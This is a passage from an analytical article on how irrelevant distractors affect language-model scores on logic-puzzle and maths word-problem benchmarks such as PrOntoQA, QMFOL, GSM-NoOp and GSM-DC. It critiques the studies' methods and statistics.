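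On puzzles with false statements and no distractors, GPT-3.5 scored 76% with one step, 79% to 81% with two to four, and 73% with five. A model that follows the chain and gets a quarter of one-step puzzles wrong should do much worse on five-step puzzles. McGinness and Baumgartner give the same explanation as Saparov and He, and add that a model could get the answer by counting how often "not" appears. GPT-4 scored at least 96% at every length, but this is less informative because a model that follows the chain and rarely makes mistakes would also show little decline. With distractors, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 94% for one step to 85% for two and 71% for three.

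The distractors also made the puzzles about three times as long, and some led away from the right chain of reasoning. For example, one puzzle states that sheep are felines and that sheep are mammals, but only the first statement leads to the answer. Without a placebo change or a filter-only test, the experiment can't separate the effect of removing the shortcut from the effect of the added difficulty.

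When McGinness and Baumgartner showed GPT-4 a solved example and asked it to reason step by step, it scored 94% on the noisy puzzles. GPT-3.5 scored only 66%. Much of GPT-4's loss in accuracy therefore came from having to answer immediately, while GPT-3.5 had trouble even when it wrote out its reasoning.

### Distractors that connect to the puzzle

A distractor about insects has no link to Sally, but other distractors share terms with the relevant facts. Shi, Zhang and Lipani (2022), in *StepGame*, introduced a test of spatial reasoning that includes both kinds. Each puzzle describes how objects lie relative to one another and asks about two of them:

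A is to the left of B.
B is above C.
Where is A relative to C?

The answer is above and to the left. As *Advancing Spatial Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) describes the benchmark, a clean puzzle that takes two steps contains exactly two facts, and a noisy one contains more. Shi and colleagues use three types of distractor, illustrated here with new examples:

| Their name for it | Example | Link to the puzzle |
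|---|---|---|
| Disconnected | E is to the right of F. | None |
| Irrelevant | D is to the right of B. | Branches off from B and leads nowhere |
| Supporting | A is above G. G is to the left of C. | Offers a second route from A to C |

A model can discard the disconnected fact once it has checked that E and F have no link to A or C. To rule out the fact that leads to D, it has to follow that branch or plan ahead. The supporting facts don't change the answer, but they may make the puzzle easier by adding a second route that is shorter than the first or can be used to check it.

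Shi and colleagues trained six small networks on clean puzzles and tested them on noisy ones. Their own design scored 85.8% on puzzles built from one relation and 31.3% on those built from five. The other five networks scored 22.6% to 70.3% with one relation and 11.5% to 24.8% with five. Guessing among the nine possible answers would give 11.1%.

They assume that a network which makes mistakes on noisy puzzles has not learned to infer spatial relations. This assumption is too strong, because a network trained only on single chains may have learned to combine relations but not to handle branches. The puzzles also mix the types of distractor at random, so it's impossible to tell from the scores which type caused the most mistakes.

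### Distractors that resemble the relevant rules

Morishita, Morio and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Deductive Reasoning from Synthetic Corpus based on Formal Logic*, made distractors that look much more like the relevant statements. Their puzzles consist of nonsense facts, and the model must decide whether they prove a hypothesis, disprove it or do neither.

Logical distractors change the form of a relevant rule. For example, "If A and B, then C" might become "if not A, but B, then C". Linguistic distractors replace a word, so that "it is not the fact that a sun rises" becomes "it is not the lion that a sun rises". A third type supplies the premises of a separate proof. A model that starts from these premises can reason correctly at every step and still reach a conclusion unrelated to the hypothesis. Discarding concepts that occur only once is much less useful here, because the statements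 of a separate proof share concepts with one another.

Morishita and colleagues tested whether training with distractors helps. They trained T5, a small language model, on puzzles with either up to 20 distractors or none, then gave it 300 further examples of the type used in the test. They counted an item as correct only if the whole proof was right.

| Training puzzles | Clean test | Noisy test |
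|---|---|---|
| Without distractors | 76.4% | 56.7% |
| With distractors | 75.2% | 66.8% |

Training with distractors raised the noisy score by 10 points and lowered the clean score by about one point. The drop from 76.4% to 56.7% probably reflects poor filtering more than a shortcut, since a guessed label doesn't count without a correct proof. On similar puzzles, GPT-4 gave the right label 52.4% of the time, but both the right label and a correct proof only 12.8% of the time. Some of its failed proofs used distractors as premises.

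Kazemi, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built the puzzles in *BoardgameQA* from rules that can contradict each other, with a ranking to settle the conflicts. In one puzzle, a frog has $81, a lion $48 and a dog $3. One rule says the frog builds a power plant near the cat's fields if it has more money than the lion and the dog combined. A higher-ranked rule forbids anyone who attacks those fields from building there. Nothing indicates that the frog attacks them, so the higher-ranked rule doesn't apply and the frog builds the plant.

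The higher-ranked rule leaves the answer unchanged in this puzzle, but establishing that requires checking whether the frog attacks. If the ranking were reversed, the check would be unnecessary. String matching doesn't help, because the text contains both "builds" and "does not build", and both rules concern the same fields. Kazemi and colleagues found that the language models of the time did poorly on such puzzles, especially when given only a few examples. Training on the puzzles improved the results, but they remained poor.

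### From none to twenty distractors

More recent benchmarks vary the amount of noise. *QMFOL* (Zheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on puzzles with 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20 distractors, using 576 puzzles at each level. The relevant rules formed chains of 5 to 20 steps, and the answer could be true, false or unknown.

Some distractors copy a relevant rule but replace one property with a new one. Suppose a relevant rule is that students who have passed an exam and taken a certain course can graduate. A distractor might then be that students who have passed the exam and play tennis can graduate. Other distractors link a property from the puzzle to between one and four new ones.

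Zheng and colleagues used a language model to turn the logical formulas into English and then back into formulas. They kept a puzzle only if a theorem prover, a program that checks logical consequences, still arrived at the intended answer. This directly tests whether the noise leaves the answer unchanged, which matters more the more closely distractors resemble the relevant rules.

| Model | No distractors | 10 distractors | 20 distractors | Points lost |
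|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 98.6% | 98.8% | 0.9 |
| GPT-5.4, with reasoning | 98.1% | 97.4% | 96.4% | 1.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 92.4% | 91.0% | 89.8% | 2.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.2% | 92.2% | 87.9% | 9.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.9% | 79.0% | 76.6% | 9.4 |
| GPT-5.4, without reasoning | 68.1% | 60.9% | 54.7% | 13.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, without reasoning | 87.7% | 73.1% | 66.2% | 21.5 |
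| Qwen3-32B | 76.7% | 62.0% | 50.4% | 26.4 |

Reasoning before answering reduced DeepSeek-V3.2's loss from 21.5 points to 2.6 and GPT-5.4's from 13.4 to 1.7. However, Qwen3-32B also reasoned first and lost the most. A high clean score did not always mean a small loss either. Qwen3.5-27B scored almost five points above DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning on the clean puzzles, but two points below it once distractors were added.

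Zheng and colleagues also tested whether added length alone lowered accuracy. Twenty distractors added about 600 tokens to a puzzle, so they added 600 tokens of meaningless filler to the clean puzzles and retested Qwen3-32B. It scored 75.7%, one point below its clean score, so the extra length explains very little of its 26-point loss with distractors. The filler was easier to recognise as irrelevant than a rule about students, so this result doesn't separate poor filtering from the loss of a shortcut. Zheng and colleagues did not suspect a particular shortcut, and their experiment is best read as a robustness test.

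Distractors sometimes helped, although overall, answers changed from right to wrong more often than the reverse. On one puzzle about animals, GPT-5.4 with reasoning wrongly answered "unknown" when there were no distractors but answered correctly when there were five.

QMFOL's distractors have a weakness similar to that of PrOntoQA's. By construction, the new properties in a distractor occur in no other statement. In puzzles whose answer is true or false, every property in the relevant rules occurs at least twice, either in two rules or in a rule and the given facts or conclusion. A program could therefore remove all the distractors from these puzzles by deleting every rule that contains a property found nowhere else. It would still have to solve the remaining puzzle, but the distractors are easier to filter out than their resemblance to the relevant rules suggests.

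### Up to 128 unrelated rules

Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026), in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, used up to 128 distractors to test 16 open-weight models. The relevant part of each puzzle is always a chain of four steps:

If X0 then X1.
If X1 then X2.
If X2 then X3.
If X3 then X4.
X0 holds. Is X4 true?

Meaningless random names replace X0 to X4. The distractors have the same form, such as "If Y0 then Y1", but share no names with the chain. Islam and colleagues report that the distractors caused only gradual losses, which varied by model and appeared at higher distractor counts.

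These results provide little evidence about whether the models followed the chain. X4 still occurs in only one rule, and without a "not", so a model can find it by string matching as easily among 128 distractors as among none. The distractors also don't block an even simpler shortcut, answering "true" every time, which is correct for every puzzle in this part of the benchmark. Islam and colleagues also found that most models remained close to perfect on chains of up to 128 steps without distractors, but the correct answer was again always "true".

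Another part of the benchmark adds a statement such as "X2 is false" to a five-step chain that implies X2 is true. The added statement changes the expected answer to "indeterminate", so it isn't noise. Models trained to follow instructions scored almost zero, and models trained to reason did better but were still unreliable.

The low scores could come from a habit of answering "true", but "true" may also have been a defensible answer, because the prompt never told the models to answer "indeterminate" when premises conflict, and in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction. A fairer check would end half of the ordinary chains with "then not X4" and add a PrOntoQA-style distractor with the opposite ending.

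Islam and colleagues also used only 20 puzzles for each number of distractors, and even a perfect score is compatible with a true accuracy of about 84%. In their original tests of small models, they stopped adding distractors once accuracy fell below 95%. A model with a true accuracy of 95% would score below 95% at any given number of distractors about a quarter of the time, so the number at which a small model appears to fail depends partly on chance.

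### What has changed since 2022

In 2022, only one of the six OpenAI models that Saparov and He tested did better than chance on PrOntoQA, and it failed on five-step problems when the sentences came in an unhelpful order. In 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved almost 99% of QMFOL's puzzles with 20 distractors, even though they required 5 to 20 steps of reasoning. The two benchmarks differ too much for an exact comparison, but irrelevant rules clearly trouble the best models much less than they did in 2022.

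Some benchmarks still allow these shortcuts. String matching still does well on JustLogic (2025), and the chains in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* reveal their answers in much the same way as the original PrOntoQA puzzles. A theorem prover can confirm that added statements don't change the answer, but not that they block a shortcut.

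## Irrelevant clauses in maths word problems

A theorem prover can check the noise in a logic puzzle because every statement translates exactly into logic. Maths word problems use everyday language, so readers have to judge which facts matter. The best-known dispute about noise in language model tests is over such judgements. One side takes a large drop in score as evidence that models match patterns instead of reasoning. The other argues that the added clauses made the questions unclear, and that the models made reasonable guesses about what the questioner wanted.

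### GSM-IC: one extra sentence

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, added one irrelevant sentence to each of 100 maths problems from GSM8K. One problem asks how many more tickets Jeanne needs for three fairground rides, to which they might add that her neighbour rides 8 kilometres to the bus station every day. They used templates to generate over 58,000 such problems, called GSM-IC, and checked by hand that the added sentences left the answers unchanged.

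Codex, an OpenAI model of the time, scored 95.0% on the clean problems when it reasoned step by step, and 72.4% on a sample of 4,000 noisy ones. Its accuracy was 63.1% when the added sentence was on the same topic as the problem, and 80.7% when it was about something else, such as a person's shoe size. Few readers would think that a shoe size affects the price of fairground rides, so unclear questions can't explain all of Codex's errors.

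Part of the drop may be a selection effect. Shi and colleagues kept only problems that at least one of their prompting methods had solved. Codex scored 95% on these problems but about 60% on a wider set of GSM8K problems, so it had probably solved some of the selected ones by luck, and almost any rewording would have lowered its score on those. They could have measured the size of this effect by testing a placebo change.

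The paper also reports that no standard prompt let Codex solve every noisy version of more than 18% of the problems. This is a strict measure, because the sample contained about 40 noisy versions of each problem. A model with an independent 95% chance of solving each version would solve all 40 only 13% of the time.

Telling Codex to feel free to ignore irrelevant information raised its score from 72.4% to 77.8%. Taking the most common of 20 answers, without that instruction, raised it to 88.1%. Codex recovered less than a quarter of the lost points even when told that some information might not matter, which is another reason to think it was mostly bad at filtering out irrelevant facts, not merely unsure what the question meant.

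Codex's mistakes took different forms. In one problem, Maria buys an $8 bar of soap that lasts two months, and the question is how much a year's supply costs. The answer is $48. The added sentence is about a neighbour who buys shampoo and moisturiser every 10 months. With one prompt, Codex used the 10 months in its calculation. With another, it multiplied $8 by 12 and answered $96, which doesn't involve the 10.

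### GSM-NoOp: clauses that look relevant

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2025) made the distractors harder to dismiss in *GSM-Symbolic*, first released in 2024. They turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates whose names and numbers could be changed, then generated 50 versions of each to form the 5,000-problem GSM-Symbolic benchmark. They also added clauses that seem relevant but don't affect the answer to the templates, and called the result GSM-NoOp because the clauses require no operation.

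In the main example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Both o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model, and Llama3-8B subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

Every model in the study did worse on GSM-NoOp. The table shows some of the results:

| Model | GSM-Symbolic | GSM-NoOp | Points lost |
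|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7% | 18.0% | 62.7 |
| Gemma2-9B | 79.1% | 22.3% | 56.8 |
| Llama3-8B | 74.6% | 18.6% | 56.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 91.7% | 54.1% | 37.6 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 63.1% | 31.8 |
| o1-mini | 94.5% | 66.0% | 28.5 |
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 77.4% | 15.3 |

The often-quoted 65-point drop is for Phi-3-mini, measured from its score of 83.7% on the original GSM8K. GSM-Symbolic is the better clean baseline because it uses the same templates as GSM-NoOp, and measuring from it gives a slightly smaller drop.

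Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that models turn statements into operations without understanding them. For example, they say models often treat the word "discount" as a signal to multiply, whatever the context. They suggest that the training data contained similar problems in which a remark like the one about small kiwis did call for a subtraction. They argue that the models' reasoning is mostly pattern matching. The suspected shortcut is therefore a habit of linking certain phrases to certain calculations, which is different from copying or string matching. GSM-NoOp would expose this habit by including phrases that should trigger no calculation.

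### Solved examples in the prompt

The paper includes a further experiment that bears on this conclusion. Each prompt normally contained eight solved problems from GSM8K. In one variation, Mirzadeh and colleagues replaced them with eight solved versions of the test problem itself, without the extra clause. In another, they used eight solved GSM-NoOp problems, whose solutions ignored the extra clauses. The scores on GSM-NoOp were:

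| Model | Standard examples | Same problem, no clause | Other problems, with clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-medium | 29.4% | 30.2% | 22.6% |
| Llama3-8B | 18.6% | 19.6% | 19.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 16.2% | 62.5% | 14.5% |
| Gemma-2B | 4.7% | 48.3% | 3.1% |

Mistral-7B solved 62.5% of the noisy problems, although it normally solved only 41.1% of the clean ones. It probably copied the steps of the solved examples and put in the new numbers. Copying gave the right answer here because the examples had no irrelevant clause to process.

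Phi-3-medium and Llama3-8B, which were better at maths, gained almost nothing from the same help. If they had been repeating a familiar sequence of steps, they should have improved as Mistral-7B did, so they evidently kept changing the calculation to account for the new clause. This is consistent with a habit of turning phrases into operations. It is also consistent with a sensible inference that the questioner meant the clause to matter, since it appeared only in the ninth version of the problem.

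The results in the last column are harder to explain as sensible inference. The models had seen eight examples showing that such clauses don't matter, yet none of the four did clearly better. For small models of that period, poor filtering or a fixed habit therefore explains the errors better than a misunderstanding of what the tester wanted. The paper reports this experiment only for small models, so the results do little to explain why GPT-4o lost 32 points.

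### Are the clauses irrelevant?

GSM-NoOp works as a noise control only if its added clauses leave the answer unchanged. This is fairly clear in the kiwi problem, because smaller kiwis still count towards the total, but less clear in other examples from the paper. In one, Liam buys school supplies at prices that apply "now", and the question asks what he should pay, "assuming that due to inflation, prices were 10% cheaper last year". The expected answer is the full price of $291, but OpenAI's o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90. A careful reader can work out that last year's prices don't matter, but "assuming" normally introduces something the solver is supposed to use.

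Another problem asks how much more 10 loaves at $9 each cost than 10 muffins at $3 each, "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The expected answer is $60, because donating the food doesn't change what it cost. Both o1 models left out the donated items and answered $39. They may have misinterpreted the situation or treated the condition as relevant because the problem included it.

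Mirzadeh and colleagues reviewed ten samples from each GSM-Symbolic template by hand and rechecked any question that fewer than two models answered correctly. They don't describe a separate check of whether readers would find the added clauses irrelevant, or report human scores. Shi and colleagues cite several psychological studies in which irrelevant information made children and even adults worse at solving problems, so people might also have lost points on GSM-NoOp.

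### The 2026 re-test

A 2026 re-test examined this question directly. The re-testers had to create new clauses because Mirzadeh and colleagues had released GSM-Symbolic but not GSM-NoOp. Benjamin Sturgeon has published the resulting dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data.

The re-test used 1,000 GSM-Symbolic problems, ten from each template. Claude Opus 4.6 was asked to add a plausible but irrelevant statement containing a number to each one, with the three examples from the original paper as a guide. Removing malformed results left 945 problems. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 then attempted these with eight solved examples in the prompt, as in the original study. Across all 945 problems, the drop in accuracy was almost the same as Mirzadeh and colleagues had found.

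Next, they had two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, each label every clause as truly irrelevant, ambiguous or actually relevant. GPT-5.5 labelled only 117 of the 945 clauses (12.4%) truly irrelevant. On these 117 problems, the three models scored between 0 and 2 points below their clean scores, and none of the differences was statistically distinguishable from zero.

One clause that passed the audit describes a 15% discount for buying at least 50 anchors, in a problem about a smaller purchase. In one that failed, three of a basketball player's baskets were later reviewed and counted as two-pointers instead of three-pointers. A solver could reasonably adjust the player's total after reading this, but the adjusted total would not match the answer key.

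The re-test used the version of GPT-4o that was current when the original paper came out, so progress since 2024 can't explain why the model's drop disappeared. It lost many points on the full set but almost none on the audited problems, so its errors depended on what the clauses said. A model that turned every number into an operation would also have been misled by the discount on anchors.

The researchers who re-tested the models conclude that the models made a reasonable inference, since people seldom mention a fact in a question unless it matters. This is plausible for the basketball clause but less convincing for remarks about size, which they also defend as a reason to change the calculation. Most people asked how many kiwis Oliver has would probably count the small ones.

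### Limits of the audit

The re-test used different clauses from those in GSM-NoOp. The similar drop on the unaudited set suggests that the two sets are alike, but different mixtures of unclear and merely difficult clauses could produce the same drop. The audit also can't show that 88% of the original clauses were unclear, because Opus 4.6 may have been bad at writing irrelevant clauses, even with instructions to avoid ambiguity.

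The two auditors often disagreed. Opus 4.6 accepted 36% of the clauses, three times as many as GPT-5.5. Their Cohen's kappa (κ) was 0.32, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If this figure refers to the choice between accepting and rejecting a clause, the auditors agreed on about 73% of the clauses, compared with 61% expected by chance, and Opus 4.6 accepted about 100 of the 117 clauses that GPT-5.5 accepted. In that case, they differed mainly because GPT-5.5 was stricter. The models' drops were also indistinguishable from zero on the larger set that Opus 4.6 accepted.

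Some of the clauses the auditors accepted are hard to distinguish from ones they rejected. GPT-5.5 accepted a clause about unpaid days off in February when the problem was about a later month, but rejected a clause about an item's price last month. Both clauses are about the past and should not affect a question about the present.

A more serious problem is that language models were used to decide which clauses were clear enough for testing language models. An auditor may call a clause ambiguous because models have trouble recognising that it is irrelevant. Filtering would then remove the problems that models get wrong, and the drop would disappear even if the weakness were real. Using a different company's model as the auditor reduces this risk, but models from different companies can share weaknesses. People's answers to the rejected problems would be better evidence. If most people also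 subtracted the baskets or the donated loaves, the questions would be at fault.

### What 117 problems can detect

The audited set is large enough to rule out the original drop but too small to detect a modest one. Suppose a model's true accuracy on such problems is 95%. The standard error of its score on 117 problems, which measures how much the score varies by chance, is:

√(0.95 × 0.05 / 117) ≈ 0.020, or 2.0 percentage points

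The 95% interval is plus or minus 3.9 points, so a drop of 2 points, or two to three problems, is well within it.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop at the usual 5% level, a test needs the drop to be about 2.8 standard errors. Here that is 2.8 × 2.0, or 5.6 points. Detecting a drop of 2 points would take:

0.95 × 0.05 × (2.8 / 0.02)² ≈ 930 problems

This is almost as many as the whole set before the audit. The calculation is approximate because it treats the clean score as exact and the problems as independent. The larger set that Opus 4.6 accepted has about 340 problems, and by the same calculation could be used to detect a drop of about 3.3 points.

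By contrast, a drop of 30 points would mean about 35 extra mistakes among the 117 problems, which would be easy to detect. The re-test is therefore strong evidence that clear distractors of this type do not cause the large drop that made GSM-NoOp famous, though a real loss of 3 or 4 points remains possible.

### Why versions of one problem are not independent

GSM-Symbolic's 5,000 problems also provide less evidence than 5,000 unrelated problems would, because they come from only 100 templates. In a problem about the price of a telephone call, a model will probably get most of the 50 versions right or most of them wrong, depending on whether it understands how the company prices calls. After a few versions, the rest add little information about how the model would do on other kinds of problem.

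A standard formula gives the number of independent problems that would be equally informative about the average score. If ρ is the correlation between the results on two versions of the same problem, that number is:

5,000 / (1 + 49ρ)

The 5,000 problems give as much information as 5,000 independent problems when ρ = 0, about 196 when ρ = 0.5, and 100 when ρ = 1. A score of 80% has a standard error of 0.6 percentage points with 5,000 independent problems and 2.9 with 196. The 2026 re-test calculated its intervals by resampling whole templates, which accounts for this effect.

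The same issue affects another claim in *GSM-Symbolic*, that most models did worse on the new versions than on the 100 original problems, even without extra clauses. The drops ranged from 0.3 points for GPT-4o to 9.2 points for one version of Mistral-7B. To test whether a drop was more than chance, Mirzadeh and colleagues compared the results from 50 sets of new versions with the score on the original problems, which they treated as fixed. But that score is also uncertain, since it comes from only 100 problems.

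Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, criticised this comparison. Phi-3.5-mini, for instance, solved 88 of the 100 original problems and averaged 82.1% on the new versions. The 95% interval around the original score runs from about 80% to 93%, so it includes the lower average. However, both scores come from the same templates, which makes the comparison more precise than it would be with unrelated problems, and this type of interval ignores that.

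### Changed names and numbers

A later re-analysis dealt with this more carefully. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, re-tested 20 of the open-weight models from the original study on the versions with new names and numbers. They did not examine GSM-NoOp. For each model, they fitted an equation of this form:

log-odds of a correct answer = a + b × V + u

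V is 0 for an original problem and 1 for a new version. The value of u represents how hard each template is for the model. The value of b shows whether new versions are harder than originals after accounting for differences between templates. To estimate the uncertainty in b, the researchers refitted the equation 2,000 times, each time on a random draw of templates with each template's versions kept together.

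Only 8 of the 20 models showed a statistically significant change, and that count is not corrected for multiple testing. Testing 20 models would produce one false positive on average even if no model had changed.

Długosz and colleagues also found that the new versions contain larger numbers. The two distributions of numbers differ by up to 12 percentage points. Mirzadeh and colleagues had acknowledged a shift towards three-digit answers but considered it too small to matter, because the models they checked were almost perfect at such arithmetic.

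In one original problem, Sophie has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings, then buys a tube of bouncy balls, which brings her total to 62 toys. The question is how many balls are in the tube, and the answer is 14. The template requires a total of at least 100 and an answer of at least 85, so it can't reproduce the original problem. Ivanova and colleagues estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all the arithmetic right 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers, and 86.6% of the time with smaller numbers closer to the original. That 4.5-point gap is not far short of the 5.9 points the model lost overall, but the estimate covers only one template.

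To measure the effect across all templates, Długosz and colleagues added up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in each problem. The sum is about 5.1 for Sophie's original problem and about 8.1 for a version with 70 blocks, 60 animals, 80 rings and a total of 350. When they included this measure in the equation, whether a problem was a new version no longer had a significant effect for four of the eight models.

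They then tried four other prompt formats on the eight models. For five of the models, the difference between original and new problems was no longer significant in any of the four formats. Asking the models to write Python code, so that a computer did the arithmetic, also removed the effect of large numbers. The researchers argue that such arithmetic errors should not count as failures of reasoning.

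With only 100 templates, the study could easily miss a real loss of a few points, so a non-significant result does not prove that nothing changed. The study also left out the OpenAI models. It mainly weakens the broad claim that new names and numbers expose a lack of reasoning in nearly every model.

Chance can't explain GPT-4o's 32-point drop on GSM-NoOp. Even if the benchmark counts as only 100 independent problems, the model's score of 63.1% has a 95% interval of roughly plus or minus 9.5 points. How to interpret the drop therefore still depends on the added clauses.

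### GSM-DC: distractors outside the solution path

One way to avoid arguments about wording is to decide what is relevant before writing the problem. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) does this in a benchmark called GSM-DC. A program first creates a graph in which each point is a quantity and each arrow shows that one quantity depends on another. It picks the quantity to ask about and fixes the path of calculations that leads to it. It then adds distractors, which may depend on quantities in the path but cannot affect them. Finally, it turns each connection into a sentence and shuffles the sentences.

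A small problem with this structure might be:

Ann has 3 pens.
Dee has as many pens as Ann, Ben and Cal together.
Ben has 1 more pen than Ann.
Cal has 4 times as many pens as Ben.
How many pens does Cal have?

The solution finds Ann's pens (3), then Ben's (4), then Cal's (16). Nobody else's number of pens depends on Dee's, so the second sentence can't affect the answer. This same-alphabet noise has the same form as the other sentences and mentions three relevant people, so a model can't discard it by its wording. It has to work backwards from Cal to see which facts it needs.

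Yang and colleagues score each solution in three ways. Step accuracy requires every calculation to be right and to use only quantities that the solution has already defined. Path accuracy requires the solution to include every necessary quantity and no unnecessary ones, but allows arithmetic errors. Answer accuracy depends only on the final answer.

Path accuracy can partly replace a filter-only test, and it has the advantage of measuring filtering while the model does the full task. But it can be too strict. A model that works out how many pens Dee has and then correctly ignores the result gets no credit, even though it filtered out the distractor in the end. Answer accuracy can be too lenient. To keep the numbers small, GSM-DC uses only remainders after division by 5, so that 16 becomes 1. This leaves five possible answers, and a guess is right about 20% of the time.

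The researchers tested six models on problems of two to five steps with 1 to 15 distractors, using 100 problems per combination. On five-step problems, Grok-3-Beta's step accuracy fell from 43% with one distractor to 19% with 15, and GPT-4.1's fell from 26% to 2%. Grok-3-Beta's 24-point drop has a 95% interval of about plus or minus 12 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Path accuracy and answer accuracy also fell, although answer accuracy stayed higher.

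The program guarantees that the distractors are irrelevant, so ambiguity about relevance can't explain these drops. The drops show that clearly irrelevant text could still mislead strong models in 2025. But more distractors also make the text longer, and the experiment had no placebo change to measure the effect of length. It also didn't include problems without distractors, so it doesn't measure the effect of the first distractor.

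### The power-law fit

Yang and colleagues describe the effect of additional distractors with a power law. If m is the number of distractors, the error rate E is roughly proportional to a power of m:

E ∝ m^δ

A larger δ means errors increase faster as distractors accumulate. For Grok-3-Beta, the researchers report a δ of about 0.11 on two-step problems and 0.49 on five-step problems. They conclude that longer reasoning makes the model more vulnerable to noise.

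The figure for five steps doesn't fit the scores, however. Grok-3-Beta's error rate rose from 57% with one distractor to 81% with 15, which is an increase by a factor of 1.42. The δ that produces this increase is:

log 1.42 / log 15 ≈ 0.13

With a δ of 0.49, the error rate would grow by a factor of 15^0.49, or about 3.8, taking it from 57% to over 200%, which is impossible. The fit may give more weight to the scores between these two points, or the researchers may have calculated it differently from the published formula. The evidence supports the fall in accuracy well, but not the claim that δ grows so steeply with the number of steps.

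### Training on noisy problems

Yang and colleagues also trained LLaMA-3.2-1B, a small model, on 30,000 problems with different amounts of noise. They then measured its step accuracy on new problems of up to 15 steps, the range covered in training:

| Noise in the training problems | Noisy test | Clean test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.9% | 82.0% |
| Light | 64.8% | 67.3% |
| Medium | 65.8% | 69.4% |
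| Heavy | 78.0% | 82.3% |

The model trained without noise scored 46 points lower on the noisy test than on the clean one. Its path accuracy was 41.3% on the noisy test and must have been at least 82.0% on the clean test, because a solution with every step right also has the right path. Most of the loss therefore came from including the wrong quantities or missing necessary ones, and much less from arithmetic.

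Training on heavy noise removed nearly all of this loss without lowering the clean score. Step accuracy checks the whole solution, so a model that had only learned to guess answers could not have done this. The improvement was much smaller on problems longer than those in training. On noisy problems of 16 to 22 steps, the model trained on heavy noise scored 18.6%, and the one trained on clean problems scored 13.2%. The model trained on heavy noise had learned to filter out irrelevant clauses well in problems of familiar length, but long problems remained hard even without noise.

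Training helps with more natural problems too. In *Cutting Through the Noise*, Anantheswaran and colleagues (2025) added irrelevant numerical information to word problems, which reduced models' scores by an average of about 26% relative to their clean scores. Fine-tuning Qwen-2 and Mistral on similar problems improved performance on the noisy ones by about 8%. We would expect this if the models had needed practice in filtering, but it doesn't rule out ambiguity, because training can also teach a model what a particular set of questioners means by "irrelevant".

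### Rewriting the problem before solving it

Another benchmark, *GSM-Noise* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), imitates real users' messy questions. Its school maths problems contain irrelevant details and may be badly organised or poorly worded. The noise lowered the scores of open-weight models such as Llama and Qwen, while closed models were less affected.

Zhang and colleagues then had models clean up the problem before solving it. Scores improved by 2% to 12% when the prompt asked for this, by 4% to 13% after training on examples, and by 3% to 25% after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. If a model does better on its own cleaned-up version of a problem, at least some of its earlier errors came from how it handled the input, not from an inability to do the maths. Qwen3-30B's results on problems with inserted symbols also supported this explanation.

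The benchmark offers only indirect evidence in the dispute over GSM-NoOp, because it mixes irrelevant facts with other kinds of disorder. Rewriting a problem also can't settle what an unclear clause means. A model that treats the donated loaves as relevant will keep them in its rewritten problem and still answer $39.

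## What noise does when there is no shortcut to block

The clauses in GSM-NoOp lowered scores partly because a sensible reader could take them as relevant. Noise can also change a model's answers when it is plainly irrelevant and blocks none of the suspected shortcuts. A tester who doesn't know the size of this effect can mistake it for evidence of copying or string matching. Studies from 2026 measured it with noise ranging from made-up words to documents on the question's topic, and average losses went from almost nothing to more than 20 points.

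### Made-up words before ordinary questions

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put 10,000 tokens of random letter strings before questions from four well-known benchmarks. Each string had three to eight letters and was not an English word. The questions themselves were unchanged, and a model that relied on telltale words or the order of the answer options could still do so, so a blocked shortcut can't explain a change in accuracy.

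The researchers used up to 500 questions from each benchmark. Each model answered every question 20 times without noise and 20 times with noise, using each of ten blocks of made-up words twice. Most models answered without reasoning first, and the rest used their lowest reasoning setting.

Let Δᵢ be the model's accuracy on question i with noise minus its accuracy without noise. Instability is the average size of this change over all N questions, whatever its direction:

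instability = (|Δ₁| + |Δ₂| + … + |Δ_N|) / N

Worst-tail degradation is the average drop in accuracy on the 10% of questions where accuracy fell most. Suppose noise lowers accuracy on one question from 90% to 50%, raises it on another from 40% to 80%, and leaves a third at 60%. Average accuracy doesn't change, but instability is (40 + 40 + 0)/3, or about 27 points.

The results on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of many academic subjects, included:

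| Model | Clean score | Change in average | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2% | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0% | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0% | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7% | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 74.9% | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

GPT-5.5's average changed by at most 0.9 points on any of the four benchmarks. Other models' averages changed more, with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gaining 8.5 points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro losing 5.9 on SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers.

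### Separating real changes from luck

Chance alone would keep measured instability above zero. If a model is right half the time on a question, two sets of 20 answers will differ in accuracy by about 12.5 percentage points on average. Chance inflates worst-tail degradation even more, because selecting the questions with the largest losses also selects for bad luck.

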